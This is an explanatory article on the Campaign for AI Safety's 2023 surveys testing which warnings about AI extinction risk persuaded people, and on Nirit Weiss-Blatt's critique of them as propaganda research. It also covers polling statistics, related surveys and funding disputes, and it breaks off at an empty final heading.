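# The Campaign for AI Safety's message-testing surveys and Nirit Weiss-Blatt's "AI Panic Campaign" critique

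## Who ran the surveys, and who objected to them?

The Campaign for AI Safety was a small advocacy group, run from Australia, that in 2023 pressed governments for a moratorium, a legally imposed halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence. Its founder, the market researcher Nik Samoylov, wanted to know which warnings would persuade ordinary people to support a moratorium, so he showed survey respondents competing phrases and arguments and compared their reactions. The warnings were mainly about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and about loss of control, the scenario in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. In the run-up to a British government summit on AI safety that November, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the surveys in a two-part newsletter series, "The AI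 Panic Campaign". She saw them as the research arm of an effort to frighten the public and politicians into restricting AI.

### Samoylov and message testing

Samoylov worked in market research. The podcast Impact Pricing (2019) introduced him as a Russian who had moved to Australia, won the University Medal in marketing at the Australian National University and worked as a consultant at Bain & Company. He launched a survey company in 2017 with Ujwal Kayande, an academic at Melbourne Business School, according to Daily Research News Online's *Aus Start-Up Automates Conjoint and Discrete Choice* (2017). The company, Conjointly, says it began in 2016 and now has more than 10,000 projects on its platform. Its description of itself names Samoylov as founder and does not mention the Campaign.

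Conjointly takes its name from conjoint analysis, a technique in which respondents repeatedly choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price. From these choices, the analyst works out how much each feature matters to them. The firm also sells monadic concept testing, in which each respondent sees and rates a single idea. Companies use such methods to pick the claims they print on consumer goods, a use that Samoylov discussed on the podcast. A campaign can use similar methods to find out which sentence about AI makes a reader support a ban.

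Campaigners use the term "message testing" for showing survey respondents different wordings or arguments to learn which change opinion most. In the cleanest design, the researcher splits respondents into groups at random, shows each group a different message and then asks everyone the same questions. Because only chance decided who read which message, a difference between the groups too large for chance to explain must come from the messages. The messages often differ in framing, meaning which aspect of an issue they stress. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), for instance, tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which argues that talk of lost jobs and damaged mental health rouses people more than talk of extinction.

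A simpler design gives everyone the same message and measures whether their views change. In a pilot study by Wilson, who favours more public communication about AI risk, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Because the study used only one article, it can't show whether another would have been more effective. People who have just read a warning may also report the concern they think the researcher wants to see.

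An opinion poll, by contrast, measures the views people hold at a given moment without testing what would change them. The Campaign also worked on one of these with the polling company Roy Morgan, surveying 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over by text message in August 2023. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reported that 57% thought AI created more problems than it solved, and 20% thought it presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. The company asked again two years later, surveying 3,543 people aged 18 and over, and its *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) put the figures at 65% and 25%. A survey that repeats its questions at intervals like this is called a tracking survey, and each round is a wave. Tracking surveys can show that opinion has changed, but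 explaining why requires other evidence.

Samoylov told reporters that the Roy Morgan figures suggested people wanted government regulation, and half a dozen Australian and trade outlets covered the story. Weiss-Blatt spoke of manipulation much more because of the message testing than because of the polling.

### The Campaign in 2023

The group appeared in the few months when the idea that AI could cause human extinction moved from specialist forums into the news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The developers carried on, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit,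 published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and company heads.

In Australia the statement reached breakfast television within days. The presenter David Koch read it out at the start of an interview with Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science (*Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*), just as Husic was releasing discussion papers on AI. Husic's department had different priorities from the campaigners for a moratorium. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2023), identified misinformation as a key issue in the paper on "responsible AI" and reported that Husic was particularly worried about protecting news. The commentator also mentioned the extinction of humanity, though hesitantly.

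It is unclear exactly when Samoylov started the Campaign, but it was publishing survey results by the beginning of June. In an earlier, undated newsletter, he asked readers to follow the Campaign's new LinkedIn and Instagram pages and to join a chat group, "AGI Moratorium HQ", with about 160 members. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) He wrote that he was focusing that month on message testing, to produce a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and how to call for a moratorium. He invited any reader to add a narrative to the next round of tests. A supporter reposted the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning and that funds much of the work on AI existential risk. The supporter added that the debate over mass outreach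 (advocacy aimed at the general public) was over. The first person to reply disagreed, but praised the testing.

Samoylov was also open about the demand itself. When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promised to look into existential risk from AI, the Campaign for AI Safety congratulated its allies and added, "let's go all the way to a moratorium". News reports sometimes made the Campaign sound milder. Women's Agenda's *Women are more sceptical of AI than men, new research finds* described it as a group working for public awareness and strong laws. But FST's *How do Australians see the role of AI*, a report on the same poll, reported that Samoylov thought the government had no time to delay a ban on developing dangerous AI.

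The Campaign had very little money and asked its readers for help with individual advertisements. It reported in the early newsletter that its account held $2,073.24, less than it cost to run the organisation for a week. On 30 June 2023, the end of the Australian financial year, it had 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). More must have passed through the account than these two figures show, because billboards and radio spots cost money, as the Roy Morgan poll presumably did. The amount and its sources are harder to establish, because the Campaign thanked donors and paying members only in general terms in its newsletters, and only paying members could see the financial reports.

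Those advertisements were modest. A trial radio spot ran for a month on two stations in Cairns, Queensland. Samoylov mainly learned from it that the script had to mention artificial intelligence several times, because some listeners would tune in halfway through. The Campaign also tested billboard designs in surveys and used the results directly in its publicity, as any commercial campaign would. By June it was putting up new billboards only in San Francisco, with a volunteer's wording and layouts.

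The Campaign also aimed some of its work at lawyers and officials. It ran a competition in which students drafted an international treaty for a moratorium on large-scale AI development. Most of the six judges were Australian legal academics and practitioners. Samoylov (2023), in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, reported publicity in a newsletter of the *Harvard Crimson*, the university's student paper. Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee won as a team, and the Campaign put the entries online free of copyright. Volunteers helped to write submissions to government consultations. During the summer these went to Britain's competition regulator, to the British government on its AI policy paper and to a parliamentary committee in South Australia. A Canadian consultation on a code of practice for generative AI followed in September.

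Petition signatures give some idea of how many people the Campaign could mobilise. Samoylov's petition to the Australian House of Representatives had 53 signatures in late June. It reached the House on 31 July, and Husic then had 90 days to answer it. A British petition by Greg Colbourn, an ally who wanted a global moratorium because of extinction risk, had 38 signatures in early August and 48 in late September. The British government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. The Campaign also advertised the street protests of PauseAI, a separate group with much the same demand.

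By then campaigners were preparing for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Campaign saw a chance to propose experts, protest outside and press governments to send delegates. In its September newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) described recent proposals from California, Washington and Brussels as a profound shift in six months, but complained that none of the current bills would prevent or delay superintelligent AI. It also asked for money to buy advertisements in London before the summit. Better-organised groups also saw the summit as an opportunity. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for limits on advanced AI, takes credit for making AI a front-page topic among British journalists and for keeping an endorsement of further scaling out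 of the summit's communiqué. That is the group's own assessment, and it would be hard to check because so many people were lobbying the same government.

There is little record of the Campaign after that autumn. By March 2026, a widely used online map of AI safety organisations listed PauseAI and ControlAI but had no entry for the Campaign among active groups. *Map of AI Safety v2* explains that the map keeps a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. A missing entry is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether the group disbanded, merged with another or went quiet.

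### Nirit Weiss-Blatt

Before she came across Samoylov's surveys, Weiss-Blatt had spent years writing about how people talk about technology. According to her contributor page at the online magazine Freethink, she is a communication researcher with a doctorate who once held a research fellowship at Annenberg, the communication and journalism school of the University of Southern California. Her book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* covers the "techlash", the turn in public and press opinion against the large technology companies in the late 2010s, and how those companies responded. She has written for *Newsweek*, *The Daily Beast* and Tech Policy Press, and regularly for Techdirt, an American blog on technology and law.

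Weiss-Blatt was already criticizing AI warnings before the Campaign published its June results. In April 2023 she wrote two articles for Techdirt. "The AI Doomers' Playbook" was about the mass media's role in promoting people who predict catastrophe. The other criticized "The AI Dilemma", a presentation by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that had earlier campaigned against social media. In *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, a blog post introducing the second article, Weiss-Blatt (2023) accused the presentation's makers of "freaking people out with dubious survey stats" and of distracting them from real issues. So she was already suspicious of how advocates use surveys, and the Campaign was using them to choose its words.

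Weiss-Blatt made that case in her newsletter, AI Panic. Her website lists both parts of "The AI Panic Campaign" alongside a guide to the frames journalists use for AI and an article on how effective altruism funded the "AI existential risk" field. According to *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a summary of the two parts in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, her targets were the Campaign and a second organisation that tested narratives on the public, the Existential Risk Observatory. Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, founded the Amsterdam group, which at first funded itself. It tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, which for Barten means media work, events, research and policy advice.

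Weiss-Blatt treated both groups as part of a much larger movement. In her review of the year, Techdirt's *2023*, she wrote that existential-risk advocates with effective altruist backing "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation", and she described an influence campaign funded by technology billionaires. A group with 37 dollars in the bank doesn't fit that description well, but her claim was about the movement as a whole, and she has since acknowledged that some of its activists are poor.

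She continued her criticism in a later issue of the newsletter, which is listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. There she discussed a study of which AI harms would move the public to act, and interpreted it as a shift in her opponents' messaging after years of talk about extinction. In December 2025 she wrote for Techdirt about a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI whose threats had led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices, and she blamed doom rhetoric for his radicalisation. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reviewed a documentary in which prominent pessimists appear beside other AI experts, and objected that the film treated the two groups as equals. She writes as a participant in the argument, calling her opponents "doomers", and ends the review by saying that China's progress in AI is a more serious threat than anything in the film.

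## What did the 2023 surveys test, and what did they find?

The Campaign for AI Safety tested billboard designs, short texts arguing for a moratorium, and names for very powerful AI. It also ran a tracking survey of American opinion. It reported most of the results to supporters in its newsletters as advice about wording, with few figures, so its conclusions are clearer than the evidence behind them.

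### Billboards, narratives and phrases

The billboard test was among the earliest. When Samoylov announced his month of message testing in the newsletter, he pointed readers to the billboard survey results but didn't say which design had done best. The Campaign also didn't mention whether anyone had tested the billboards it put up in San Francisco in June. A survey can only show how people react to a poster they have been asked to look at, and drivers don't have to look at a billboard.

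Samoylov also tested narratives, texts meant to convince a reader that a moratorium was necessary. Supporters could contribute their own, which was an easy way to collect arguments that a market researcher might not have thought of. It also increased the number of competing texts, which made it more likely that the winner was merely lucky.

In mid-June the Campaign published advice from its latest research, which covered public opinion on AI safety and a logical case that AI is unsafe. It recommended creating urgency about the danger, explaining why AI could become uncontrollable, and encouraging optimism about international cooperation. The last recommendation suggests Samoylov thought people needed both to fear AI and to believe that countries could agree on a halt. It is unclear whether the advice came from the supporters' narratives or from a separate survey.

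There is no sign that the planned handbook on communicating existential risk ever appeared. The Campaign for AI Safety didn't mention it in its end-of-June report on protests, petitions and policy submissions, or when it announced the Roy Morgan poll and the tracking survey later that summer. Samoylov may have abandoned the plan, or used what he learned only in the Campaign's own advertising.

The tests of "God-like AI", a name for systems far beyond human ability, are better documented. The Campaign for AI Safety first found that the phrase didn't resonate well, especially with older people. In early June it published a follow-up comparing the phrase with alternatives on agreeableness and concern. No phrase with a similar meaning did better on both. "Superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" were more agreeable but less concerning,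 while "uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" were the reverse.

The choice of phrase therefore depends on the campaigner's goal. "Killer AI" may alarm people but fail to persuade them if they think the speaker is exaggerating. The Campaign settled on "godlike AI" as a decent working term, particularly for younger audiences, after first judging it less favorably. It didn't explain what it meant by agreeableness, which could mean that people agreed with a claim containing the phrase or just that they liked the words. It also didn't give the sample size, the country or any percentages with these results, so the differences may have been large or trivial.

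The Campaign also found that the spelling "godlike AI" did better than "God-like AI". The capital letter may have put off some religious readers, or the difference may be due to chance, but nobody can tell which without the figures.

The poor reception among older people may have had little to do with the phrase. In an April 2023 poll of 1,000 American citizens, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may react less strongly to any warning about AI, including this one. A researcher has to compare several phrases within the older group to find one that suits them.

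According to the Ben's Bites summary of Weiss-Blatt's articles, the safety groups also found that "dangerous AI" resonated more with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" worked better for Democrats. The summary doesn't include figures, and because it treats the Campaign and the Existential Risk Observatory together, it doesn't specify which of them ran the test.

### Tracking opinion in America and Australia

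The Campaign's tracking survey asked Americans how they saw existential risk from AI. After the second wave, on 27 and 28 August 2023, the Campaign reported that these views had remained steady. More people seemed to agree that advanced AI would be incorrigible, meaning that humans couldn't correct it, and that AGI would arrive soon. Two waves are weak evidence of a trend, because even with 1,000 people in each, chance alone can easily move a result by about 4 percentage points.

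The steadiness is plausible, because other pollsters found much the same. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue the group updated until January 2024, lists four YouGov polls on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support fell from 69% to 58% during April 2023 and then hardly moved, with 56% in June and 58% in August. The one-sentence statement on extinction made headlines in the meantime, apparently without much effect on these answers.

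AI Impacts listed 45 surveys it considered high-quality and named two of the Campaign's 2023 surveys among a handful whose quality it was uncertain about. It noted that the Campaign was an advocacy organisation in favour of caution, but it attached the same note to the AI Policy Institute and included that group's polls. AI Impacts didn't say why it left the Campaign's surveys out, but advocacy alone can't have been the reason.

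In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov noted at the time that Samoylov's company, Conjointly, got similar results when it asked the same question. This agreement with a much larger pollster is a small point in Samoylov's favour, but it doesn't show that the message tests were reliable.

The Roy Morgan poll, which the Campaign commissioned in Australia, measured existing views and didn't compare messages. If its 1,481 respondents had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points for the 57% who thought AI created more problems than it solved, and about 2 points for the 20% who saw a risk of human extinction within two decades. Agreeing that this risk exists is a much weaker claim than expecting extinction, and journalists and campaigners could easily confuse the two.

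By the same arithmetic, the rises of 8 and 5 points in the 2025 repeat poll are larger than chance would readily explain, though that poll's sample left out 16- and 17-year-olds.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's media tests

The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam group that Weiss-Blatt also criticised, published its methods and figures in more detail than the Campaign did. It tested whole news items, whereas the Campaign had tested phrases and short texts. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* examined how news articles and videos affected awareness among Americans and the Dutch. In April 2023 the group ran a larger round in the United States, with participants from the online survey-recruitment platform Prolific.

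This round covered seven articles and videos, with 50 people for each. Participants answered questions, read or watched one item, and then answered the questions again. One question was whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that "yes" and "maybe" answers together rose from 61% to 73% on average, and "yes" alone from 24% to 39%. Another question was whether the US government should impose the pause if the laboratories didn't act quickly. "Yes" and "maybe" answers together rose from 56% to 69%, and "yes" alone from 22% to 35%.

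The combined figure makes support look broader than it was. Even after the warnings, most participants didn't answer "yes" to either question. The share answering "maybe" about the laboratories barely changed, from 37% to 34%, while the share answering "no" fell from 39% to 27%. Some people probably moved from "no" to "maybe" and others from "maybe" to "yes", but the overall percentages don't show how many did each.

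The Observatory also asked how likely participants thought human extinction was, and how concerned they were about AI on a scale from 0 to 10. The average changes for each item, as the Existential Risk Observatory reported them, were these:

| Item | Change in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Change in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 | +1.3 |
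| CNBC, video | +9 | +1.3 |
| CNN, video | +9 | +1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about +8 | +0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about +4 | +0.9 |

The article by Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, called for shutting down advanced AI development. The article by Barten, the Observatory's founder, ranked near the bottom on the first measure, so the group at least didn't hide an unflattering result. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the Fox News video did as well as *The Economist* on the chance of extinction but came last on concern.

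The Observatory suggested that trust explained much of the pattern. More than 80% of participants shown an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time* had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But the items also differed in content. On CNN the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI experiments must be paused, and on CNBC the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for a six-month pause. The Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI. Participants shown the CNN and CNBC items were the most likely to answer "yes" on a pause by laboratories, at 54% each, which is unsurprising because they had just heard an expert argue for a pause. To isolate the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same item under different outlets' names.

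There was also no control group of people who answered the same questions twice but saw something unrelated in between. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being asked twice. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's post wrote that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and that 300 people, the total given for the pause questions, might be too few. The Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change.

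The reply is right about the averages, since a 15-point rise in "yes" answers among 300 people who answered both times is too large to be chance. But the ranking of the seven items is weak evidence of which outlet works best. With 50 people per item, two equally persuasive items can differ by almost 20 points on a yes-or-no question by chance.

To measure how many people thought of AI unprompted, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counted people as aware if they named AI or something similar ("robots" qualified, "technology" didn't). Before seeing any warning, 6.9% did so in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. The group called this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. Two later surveys found awareness of 15% in April 2024 and then 24%, according to *24% of the US public is now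 aware of AI xrisk*. The post calls the method rough because some participants didn't take every question seriously, and it puts more weight on the rise than on the exact number.

In April 2023 about 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction unprompted, while 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about it when asked directly. The samples and questions differ, so the gap isn't exact, but many people evidently express concern when asked about a danger they wouldn't have thought of themselves. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in older polls. In 2017 half of one sample agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but a year later respondents to another survey placed AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks.

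### How chance and timing can mislead

An invented example shows how large a message test has to be. Suppose that 300 people read wording A and another 300 read wording B, and that 48% of the first group and 54% of the second then support a moratorium. B seems to be ahead by 6 points. For two separate groups chosen at random, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 300 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 300) ≈ 0.08,

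or about 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 2-point lead for A to a 14-point lead for B. A campaigner who had to print one of them tomorrow could reasonably choose B, but shouldn't tell anyone that B has been shown to work better. If B really were 6 points better, the researcher would need roughly 1,100 people per wording to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

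The margin of error is larger for subgroups. If only 100 of the people who read each wording are Republicans, the same 6-point gap among them has a margin of about 14 points. Researchers need either very large samples or very large effects to support claims that one phrase suits Republicans and another suits Democrats, or that a phrase fails with older people. A difference between subgroups is even harder to establish, because the researcher has to estimate the gap in each group and then compare the two.

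YouGov ran a real test of about this size in April 2023, randomly dividing 1,000 respondents among three versions of a question about a six-month pause. A plain version got 57% support. A version mentioning the technology leaders who had called for a pause and their fears of "profound risks" got 61%, and one that added the critics' arguments got 60%. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. That is a fair reading, but with about 333 people per version, each comparison has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points, so the poll was too small to rule out an effect of several points.

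Testing many messages at once can also make chance differences look real. Suppose, again as an invented case, that a campaigner tests ten equally good messages on 300 people each, with true support of 50% for every message. On average, the top message will score about 54% and the bottom one about 46% by chance. That gap is slightly larger than the 8-point margin for a single comparison, so a campaigner who compares only the top and bottom messages will often find a "significant" difference where none exists. With 100 people per message, the average top score rises to about 58%.

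Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The top message is usually lucky as well as good, so its score overstates how well it will do next time. With twenty equally good messages instead of ten, the expected top score rises from about 54% to about 55%, which is why an open call for narratives needs a larger test or a second one. The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new people. In the invented case, its support would fall back to 50% on average. The Campaign did return to "God-like AI" for a second study, which is better than relying on one, but it didn't publish figures from the two studies side by side in its newsletter.

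Larger samples don't show whether the effects last. Someone who has just read a warning still has its arguments in mind and hasn't yet talked to a sceptical friend or returned to more immediate worries. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects and recommended following people over time. YouGov's polls hint that support can fade quickly. Support was 69% in its first poll, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, and 61% when it used the same wording later in April. However, YouGov had also changed the order of the questions and polled only citizens, which may explain part of the drop.

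Support didn't collapse when YouGov added the critics' case, which suggests that it could survive at least a sentence of opposition, but this doesn't show whether it could survive months of it. To find out whether a message has a lasting effect, a researcher would have to contact the same people weeks later and compare them with people who never read it, because everyone's views may change in the meantime. For example, between December 2022 and April 2023, awareness in the Observatory's surveys nearly doubled among people who hadn't yet seen any of its test material, and the Observatory thought news coverage of ChatGPT was the likely reason.

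## Was the testing propaganda research?

Weiss-Blatt's series appeared in mid or late October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. According to Ben's Bites, which summarised both parts, she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of testing narratives to manipulate public opinion. In her account, they wanted to bring a fringe belief in human extinction into the mainstream and make AI seem so dangerous that politicians would accept severe legal restrictions, and their next target was the summit. The summary's writer cautioned that some of the newsletter's own biases might have crept in.

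The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) replied in a newsletter the same month, complaining that Weiss-Blatt had selected screenshots from its website to fit "a contrived narrative". It added that thanks to her more people knew about its work, "even if ill-informed". The newsletter carried only the organisation's name, so it is unclear whether Samoylov wrote the reply. The Campaign didn't say which screenshots were misleading or what she had left out, so its readers couldn't judge the complaint. But the complaint suggests that she found her evidence on the Campaign's own website.

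### Fear and truth

Weiss-Blatt objected that the groups used surveys to find the narratives that best convince people AI will cause human extinction. The surveys couldn't show whether it will. For example, the Campaign found that "uncontrollable AI" worried people more than "godlike AI", but this isn't evidence about whether engineers can control AI.

A true warning is of little use if people don't understand it, and the obvious way to find out whether they do is to ask them. Health authorities test the warnings on cigarette packets for this reason. Few people call that manipulation, because scientists had shown that smoking kills before anyone tested the labels. Experts disagree much more about extinction from AI. Whether readers see Samoylov's surveys as preparation for a public warning or for a scare will probably depend on how real they think the danger is.

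Part of the objection holds even if the danger is real. A campaigner who uses names such as "uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" assumes what they need to show, and someone who chooses words by how much those words worry people has no reason to avoid such names.

The Campaign also measured agreeableness, and it kept "godlike AI" although "killer AI" caused more concern. This suggests that it wasn't trying to cause as much fear as possible. But the choice is weak evidence that the Campaign cared about accuracy, because agreeableness also measures what an audience will accept. The advice to explain why AI could become uncontrollable is better evidence of good faith, since readers can at least check an explanation.

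Wilson, whose pilot study tested a single article on superintelligence, denied that advocates like him wanted to spread panic. He argued that competition prevents AI companies from slowing down voluntarily, so only a mass movement could win enough time for safety research. That is a sincere reason to persuade people, but it also gives an advocate a strong incentive to use whatever messages work.

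### Different words for different people

According to Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt also accused the groups of tailoring their messages to people's age, gender and politics. The Campaign recommended "godlike AI" especially for younger audiences, so that description is at least partly fair.

Tailoring a message becomes deceptive when the versions contradict each other, or when the speaker would be embarrassed if one group heard what the other was told. A doctor can explain the same illness differently to a child and to a colleague without deceiving either. "Dangerous AI" for Republicans and "superintelligent AI" for Democrats don't contradict each other. Samoylov believed that advanced AI would be both, and he could have used both phrases on the same poster.

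How a campaign delivers its messages also matters. Online advertisers can show each voter a different claim, and opponents can't answer a claim they never see. Anyone nearby could see the Campaign's billboards or hear its radio spot. The Campaign also published its finding about older people in a newsletter that they could read.

### Was the belief fringe?

By the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt had quoted advocates celebrating their success. In her review of the year for Techdirt, she reported that Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, had said that fears of extinction from AI "have largely won the public debate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was pleased that the threat was "going mainstream". These remarks show that the belief was spreading, but not that campaigners had made it look more respectable than it was. Leading AI scientists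 had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, and their views didn't depend on Samoylov's choice of words.

Public support for restrictions wasn't marginal either. In its October newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety shared a British poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI wanted that result, and the wording may have helped, but few pollsters could get 60% for a fringe idea.

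Expert opinion is harder to establish, and it became the subject of a separate dispute in early 2024. AI Impacts, whose catalogue of opinion polls left out the Campaign's surveys, had asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents put it at 5% or more. The group had invited about 20,000 researchers and received answers from 2,778, roughly one in seven.

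Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some told respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually be built, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction and that such speculation was a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply.

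Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker associated with effective altruism, and from other backers of the movement. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the industry and its regulation, and she predicted a backlash. Her comment didn't address the survey's method.

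Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers worried about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. As for bias, she joked that she could denounce effective altruism, and said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction. She added that beliefs at AI Impacts varied more than people thought. Her team had also tried to answer earlier criticism by inviting more people from more conferences. Grace had led the survey four times by October 2025 (Grace, 2025).

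Grace's reply about funding is persuasive, because a donor's motives can't change what 2,778 people answered. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich and Mitchell. A question that assumes superhuman machines will exist can only measure fear of those machines, and because six in seven invitations went unanswered, the average researcher may think differently from those who responded.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by contrast, drew on thousands of researchers' survey answers, which a team member spent a summer reading and sorting. Existential risk wasn't among the ten most common concerns. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. Few of these researchers seem to regard extinction as the main problem with AI, so "fringe" is a fair description of that view. It is a poor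 description of the view that extinction is possible, because many researchers in Grace's survey didn't dismiss it.

Experiments can also test Van Erven's worry about a smokescreen. According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people remained concerned about AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The finding is about readers, so talk of extinction could still displace other topics in parliaments or newspapers.

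### From alarm to criminal law

Weiss-Blatt's summariser listed surveillance and the criminalisation of AI research among the restrictions that the groups wanted. A moratorium would need both in some form, because a government would have to find out who was training large models and punish companies that ignored the ban. The Campaign's demand was therefore more coercive than the word "pause" suggests, though any law with penalties is coercive.

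The harshest proposals Weiss-Blatt documented came from other organisations. In *2024*, an article for Techdirt, she reported that the Center for AI Policy wanted "civil and criminal liability" for developers. Gladstone AI, which wrote an action plan under a $250,000 contract with the American government, thought releasing some models could justify jail. According to Weiss-Blatt, the protest group Stop AI once proposed life imprisonment for exceeding a limit on computing power and later deleted the proposal.

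She also noted that such limits can quickly look foolish. The Center for AI Safety had proposed a ban on openly released models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The ban would have covered Llama 2, which Meta had already published. That is a good argument against writing fixed thresholds into law, but it doesn't show that the people who proposed them were exaggerating their fears.

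The Campaign was open about what it wanted from governments and published its petitions, submissions and draft treaties. But its message tests could have misled it about how much support it had. A respondent who says AI development should stop hasn't agreed to inspections of data centres or prison for engineers. To find out whether respondents would support such measures, Samoylov would have had to tell them what burdens a moratorium would impose and ask again.

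### The money behind the movement

In her 2023 review for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on AI existential risk since 2014, mainly through Open Philanthropy. A year later she put the figure at $1.6 billion and called the movement "top-down". About two-fifths of the new total was $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had obtained by converting a single cryptocurrency donation. Open Philanthropy also paid for technical research, so the total is a poor measure of how much anyone spent on persuading the public.

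Weiss-Blatt had more specific evidence of coordination. In her 2026 review of the documentary *The AI Doc*, she reported that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk.

There is no sign that any of these large sums reached the Campaign for AI Safety, whose account was almost empty. Some of its donors may have been effective altruists, since supporters reposted its appeals on the movement's forum, but it would still have been much poorer than the organisations Weiss-Blatt was describing. Her funding argument is about the movement that helped make extinction a political subject and explains little about who commissioned these surveys.

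The argument spread much further than the surveys did. In a *Fortune* article, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had cited Weiss-Blatt's research to claim that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". As evidence, he noted that 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of donations.

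Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of different parties recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the movement was more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt believed. He added that most people's fears about AI concerned cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talked about. This is a serious problem for Sacks's argument. Weiss-Blatt herself has since described the extinction narratives as having "failed to resonate with the public", according to her newsletter's listing on Reletter. If that is right, those narratives can hardly explain why so many Americans distrust AI.

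The host of the podcast Keen On America introduced the campaign Nirit Weiss-Blatt described as "supposedly orchestrated" and remarked that Silicon Valley was fond of conspiracy theories, but conceded after talking to her that her analysis wasn't "entirely absurd". Wang (2026) repeated the charge that October in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper the *Stanford Review*. It alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown through political committees, charities, research groups and advocates.

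### Ng's letter and the attack on Altman's home

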